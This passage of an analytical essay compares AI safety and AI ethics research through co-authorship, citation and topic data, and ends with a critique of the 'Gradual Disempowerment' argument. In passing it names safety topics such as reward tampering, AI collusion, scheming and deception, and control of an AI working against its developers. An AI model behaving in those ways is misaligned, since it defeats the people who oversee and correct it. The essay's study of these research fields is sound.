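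But 51 percent of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers were mixed, meaning that their work matched keywords from both lists. The three published percentages fit together exactly if there are only two groups of authors, so the calculation apparently left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. Leaving them out would remove the people most likely to work across the divide. However, the safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", so a fairness researcher who validates a method could count as mixed without ever having met a safety researcher. Roytburg and Miller have released their code and data, so it should be easy to check how they treated the mixed authors.

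Roytburg and Miller looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and found the best-connected 5 percent of authors on 88.1 percent of those chains. The best-known claim from the study is that 5 percent of papers carry more than 85 percent of the links between the fields, but the underlying results rank authors, not papers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. A few people with very many co-authors will be on most of the shortest chains in any such network, so the result is almost no evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

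Another result makes the fields look less far apart. Only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers could reach each other in five steps or fewer, compared with 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs. The safety–ethics figure was still below the 21.5 percent found under random labels.

Many of the "safety" authors may also not belong to the safety community. Silva reclassified 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled safety, and only 27 percent met a narrower definition. Most of the rest were about the reliability of ordinary models or about machine learning in general. The homophily figure may therefore mostly describe engineers who make models more robust.

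Some collaboration also takes place outside conference papers. Roytburg and Miller criticize the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 for largely neglecting bias and fairness. But the report's authors include Emma Strubell, who helped start the debate about AI's carbon emissions, and Deborah Raji, who led the follow-up to *Gender Shades*.

### Why the groups seldom meet

In the survey by Bo and colleagues, technical researchers reported the least collaboration across disciplines. Most of the 93 respondents came through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the groups together, so technical researchers elsewhere may well collaborate even less.

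Some interviewees thought that finding people was a bigger obstacle than disagreement. One said it was "not easy" to connect experts in human-centered AI with people who wanted to learn from them. The shared conference helped only a little. A governance researcher said "the safety groups have money and presence" there, and another participant said attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year". One technical researcher suspected that safety people are prejudiced against universities because much of the good safety research came from elsewhere. If so, that would help explain why they skip an academic conference like FAccT.

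AI companies may be inward-looking in general. *What holds AI safety together*, a LessWrong post that maps co-authorship within the safety field, describes the leading labs as "surprisingly insular". It places universities at the center of the network, with a few people who have several affiliations connecting the rest. If a lab's researchers seldom write papers with other safety researchers, the absence of papers with ethicists is only weak evidence that they are shunning ethicists in particular.

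Safety researchers encounter some ethics research at their own conferences. In 2025 the machine-learning and language-processing conferences in Silva's sample accepted 836 ethics papers and 1,255 safety papers. But almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the biggest, concern privacy. Work on governance, participation and accountability appears mostly at FAccT and AIES, where safety researchers rarely publish. The three ethics conferences in the sample accepted only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers. A safety researcher who knows AI ethics only from machine-learning and language-processing conferences will have seen methods for protecting data and equalizing error rates, but probably nothing about data workers.

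### Papers that refer to the other field

Co-authorship is a poor measure of whether researchers read each other's work, because two people can do so for years without writing a paper together. Citations would be a better measure, but Roytburg and Miller decided against using them because citations are noisy, and nobody seems to have published a count of how often the two fields cite each other.

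The closest available evidence comes from the latest version of a study by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, which covers 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers. They found that 60 percent of the safety papers never refer to ethics, while 75 percent of the ethics papers never refer to safety. A reference may not mean much, since many conferences ask authors for an ethics statement, and a single sentence there could count as one.

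Real engagement is rare. Only 163 papers, or 4.6 percent, discuss the other field in any substantial way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sort these by their attitude, and their published counts and percentages imply this breakdown:

| Attitude to the other field | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges it but avoids the points of conflict | 48 | 24 |
| Looks for common ground and spells out disagreements | 38 | 21 |
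| Mainly tries to discredit it | 6 | 26 |
| All three | 92 (5.2%) | 71 (4.0%) |

The safety papers are a little more likely to engage with the other side and much less likely to attack it. This fits Häggström's impression that most of the demands for the other side to be quiet came from ethicists. But the numbers are small, and a language model classified the papers. Human checks on 272 papers agreed with it reasonably well (a kappa of 0.68 for whether a paper engages), but a few dozen errors among 3,555 papers could change the table a lot. Forum posts, where the jokes about ethicists appear, are also not counted among the safety papers.

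Some of this engagement concerns accountability, one of the five disputed subjects. Of the 38 safety papers that look for common ground, 13 discuss how public overseers can get the knowledge and legal authority they need, for example through independent audits. Only one of the 21 ethics papers that look for common ground does, though seven of the 26 hostile ethics papers do. So ethicists haven't dropped the subject, but at least a few safety researchers have evidently thought hard about it.

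### What safety papers study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also labeled the safety papers by topic, from a list of 56 risks. They name several risks that appear almost only in ethics papers, and these include parts of four of the five disputed subjects:

- software that manages workers (labor);
- data collection without consent (surveillance);
- the unequal effects of climate change and other environmental damage (environmental cost);
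- the lack of any way to contest an automated decision (accountability).

Safety papers have their own topics, such as agents that tamper with their reward signal, systems that improve themselves, and AI systems that collude.

Ethics and safety researchers who study the same topic often want different things from the research. Both study how to explain a model's decisions. An ethics researcher might ask whether a woman whose loan application was rejected can use the explanation to appeal or to improve her chances next time. A safety researcher is more likely to want to know what is happening inside the model, so that people can monitor and control it. Ethics papers on governance are mostly about who is liable when a system does harm, while safety papers are more often about how to keep it reliable throughout its life. When a model's data changes after training, ethics researchers check whether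 the model stays fair and safety researchers check whether it still works.

Safety and ethics papers are growing more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a program that turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. The average similarity between the two fields' papers has risen over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the typical ethics paper. That may mean safety researchers are taking up ethical concerns. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that the recent convergence could come from researchers writing with AI tools, which make prose more alike. Both fields have also turned to studying language models, so their abstracts would share more words even if neither group read the other's work.

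### Published safety research and its reputation

Almost three quarters of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's count are about three technical subjects: interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), red teaming, and training models to behave as intended. Only 28, or 1.3 percent, are mainly about scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risk, or methods of controlling an AI that may be working against its developers. Many people nonetheless associate AI safety with rogue superintelligence and engineered plagues.

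Critics who say that safety researchers only study the apocalypse are therefore oversimplifying the field, as ethics scholars complain others do to theirs. These critics have less excuse, since bias really is the largest subject in AI ethics. But the conference counts omit relevant work in both fields. Much of the research on catastrophic risk appears in preprints, company reports and forum posts, and much of the research on data workers appears in books and sociology journals. Silva's sample includes none of these. Topic labels also don't show why the research was done. For example, a paper on a model's internal workings counts as interpretability, even though its purpose may be to detect when the model is lying.

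Silva focused more on which groups the safety papers leave out. Eight of the papers mention race, six of them only in passing, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. This is partly because the classification rules count most research on social bias in language models as ethics. But the rules don't explain two other findings as easily. Ninety-one safety papers evaluate harm and trustworthiness, a category that explicitly includes biased outputs, yet none discusses race at length. Of the 254 papers across both fields that focus on race, only three describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

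Silva also finds that only 11 percent of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the rules for counting such mentions exclude catastrophic risk. An abstract about preventing human extinction, for example, wouldn't count as mentioning harm to people.

The difference in methods is more informative. About 1 percent of safety papers include a study of people, compared with 10.5 percent of ethics papers. Audits appear in 0.4 percent of safety papers and 4.9 percent of ethics papers. Safety advocates often call for independent audits, but most of the people with experience doing them work in AI ethics.

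The same boundary appears in the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, which list the dangers that would require them to add safeguards or stop. Silva reports that most don't include discrimination among these dangers. NVIDIA's does, and the company refers cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent AI ethics committee. Cohere's also covers discriminatory outcomes.

### Safety writing on labor and power

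Some safety writers have written about labor and power in their own terms. The most ambitious attempt is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). David Krueger, one of its six authors, later mentioned AI ethics in half a sentence of a blog post.

They argue that humanity could lose control without any AI rebelling. They say economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60 percent of America's national income, and consumers do about 70 percent of its spending. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge will lose to those that don't, and wages will disappear. A government funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies will use their new wealth to influence laws and public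 opinion in favor of replacing more people, which will make them even richer. In the worst case, people won't be able to afford food or land even though the economy is booming.

Labor and corporate power are central to this argument, so one would expect it to cite ethics research on them. The sections from the introduction through the account of how modern states work cite very little. Kulveit and colleagues rely on economists such as Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz for the effects on workers, on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly for the state, and on research into cultural evolution for culture. They cite safety writers, including Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, for the risk itself. They do cite a 2022 review of the ethics of AI recruiting, but only as evidence that companies use AI in hiring. They also cite Tarleton Gillespie, a scholar of online platforms, on how technology shapes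 culture. The argument in these sections doesn't draw on studies of data workers or corporate capture. The paper also surveys related discussions, so the citations in its argument don't necessarily show everything Kulveit and colleagues have read.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) builds on the idea by turning a scenario of this kind into a flowchart, in which widespread use of AI pushes people out of paid jobs until they can't meet their basic needs. It classifies the risk as unintentional. A scholar of corporate power would probably object that employers decide to replace workers and can be held responsible for it.

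Safety researchers also study AI-assisted coups, which are among the 56 risks on Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's list. Coups are about power, but safety researchers worry that a small group will seize it suddenly, whereas ethics scholars mostly write about companies that already have it.

In at least one prominent account of existential risk, Atoosa Kasirzadeh deliberately includes the ethicists' subject. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, the two researchers behind the topic counts, her gradual scenario puts today's algorithmic bias and a future loss of control on the same continuum, as cases of unequal power and shrinking human agency. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, examines hers together with the one by Kulveit and colleagues.

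### Neglect or a different question

Safety writers could defend the missing citations by saying they ask a different question. Researchers on data work study how companies treat people whose labor they need, while Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens when nobody's labor is needed. If every annotator in Nairobi and Caracas got a secure contract and a decent wage tomorrow, AI could still replace them next year. Surveys of present conditions cannot show what would happen then, so an economic model of falling wages is more useful.

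Some safety advocates know about the ethicists' subjects but rank them lower. Asked in 2023 about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark replied that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva quotes this as an example of what is wrong with the safety movement. The remark is dismissive, but Tegmark was judging importance, and reading more papers on surveillance might not have changed his view.

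This defense works less well where the two fields make claims about the same facts. Kulveit and colleagues say that companies will prefer AI partly because human labor comes with minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while AI is almost unregulated. But AI depends on human labor that often escapes those rules. Hara and colleagues (2018) found in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* that few workers on that platform earned more than the American minimum wage. The contrast between regulated people and unregulated machines is therefore too simple. The research on this labor could also help with prevention. A law like the one that Tubaro and colleagues recommend for supply chains might stop companies from avoiding their obligations by handing work to an AI. Kulveit and colleagues could use such ideas, since they say that nobody has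 a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment.

The data workers also complicate the main premise, that systems stay roughly aligned with people's interests as long as they depend on people's labor. AI companies have depended on annotators in Venezuela and Madagascar, but those annotators had hardly any influence over them. Each worker was easy to replace, and most were far from the companies that profited. Evidently it isn't enough for people to be needed as a group. They also need some means of acting together, such as a union or a government that will take their side. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that economies and states don't satisfy everyone, so these cases don't refute their argument. But the cases suggest that people can lose their influence well before machines take their jobs, and including them would strengthen an argument about gradual disempowerment.
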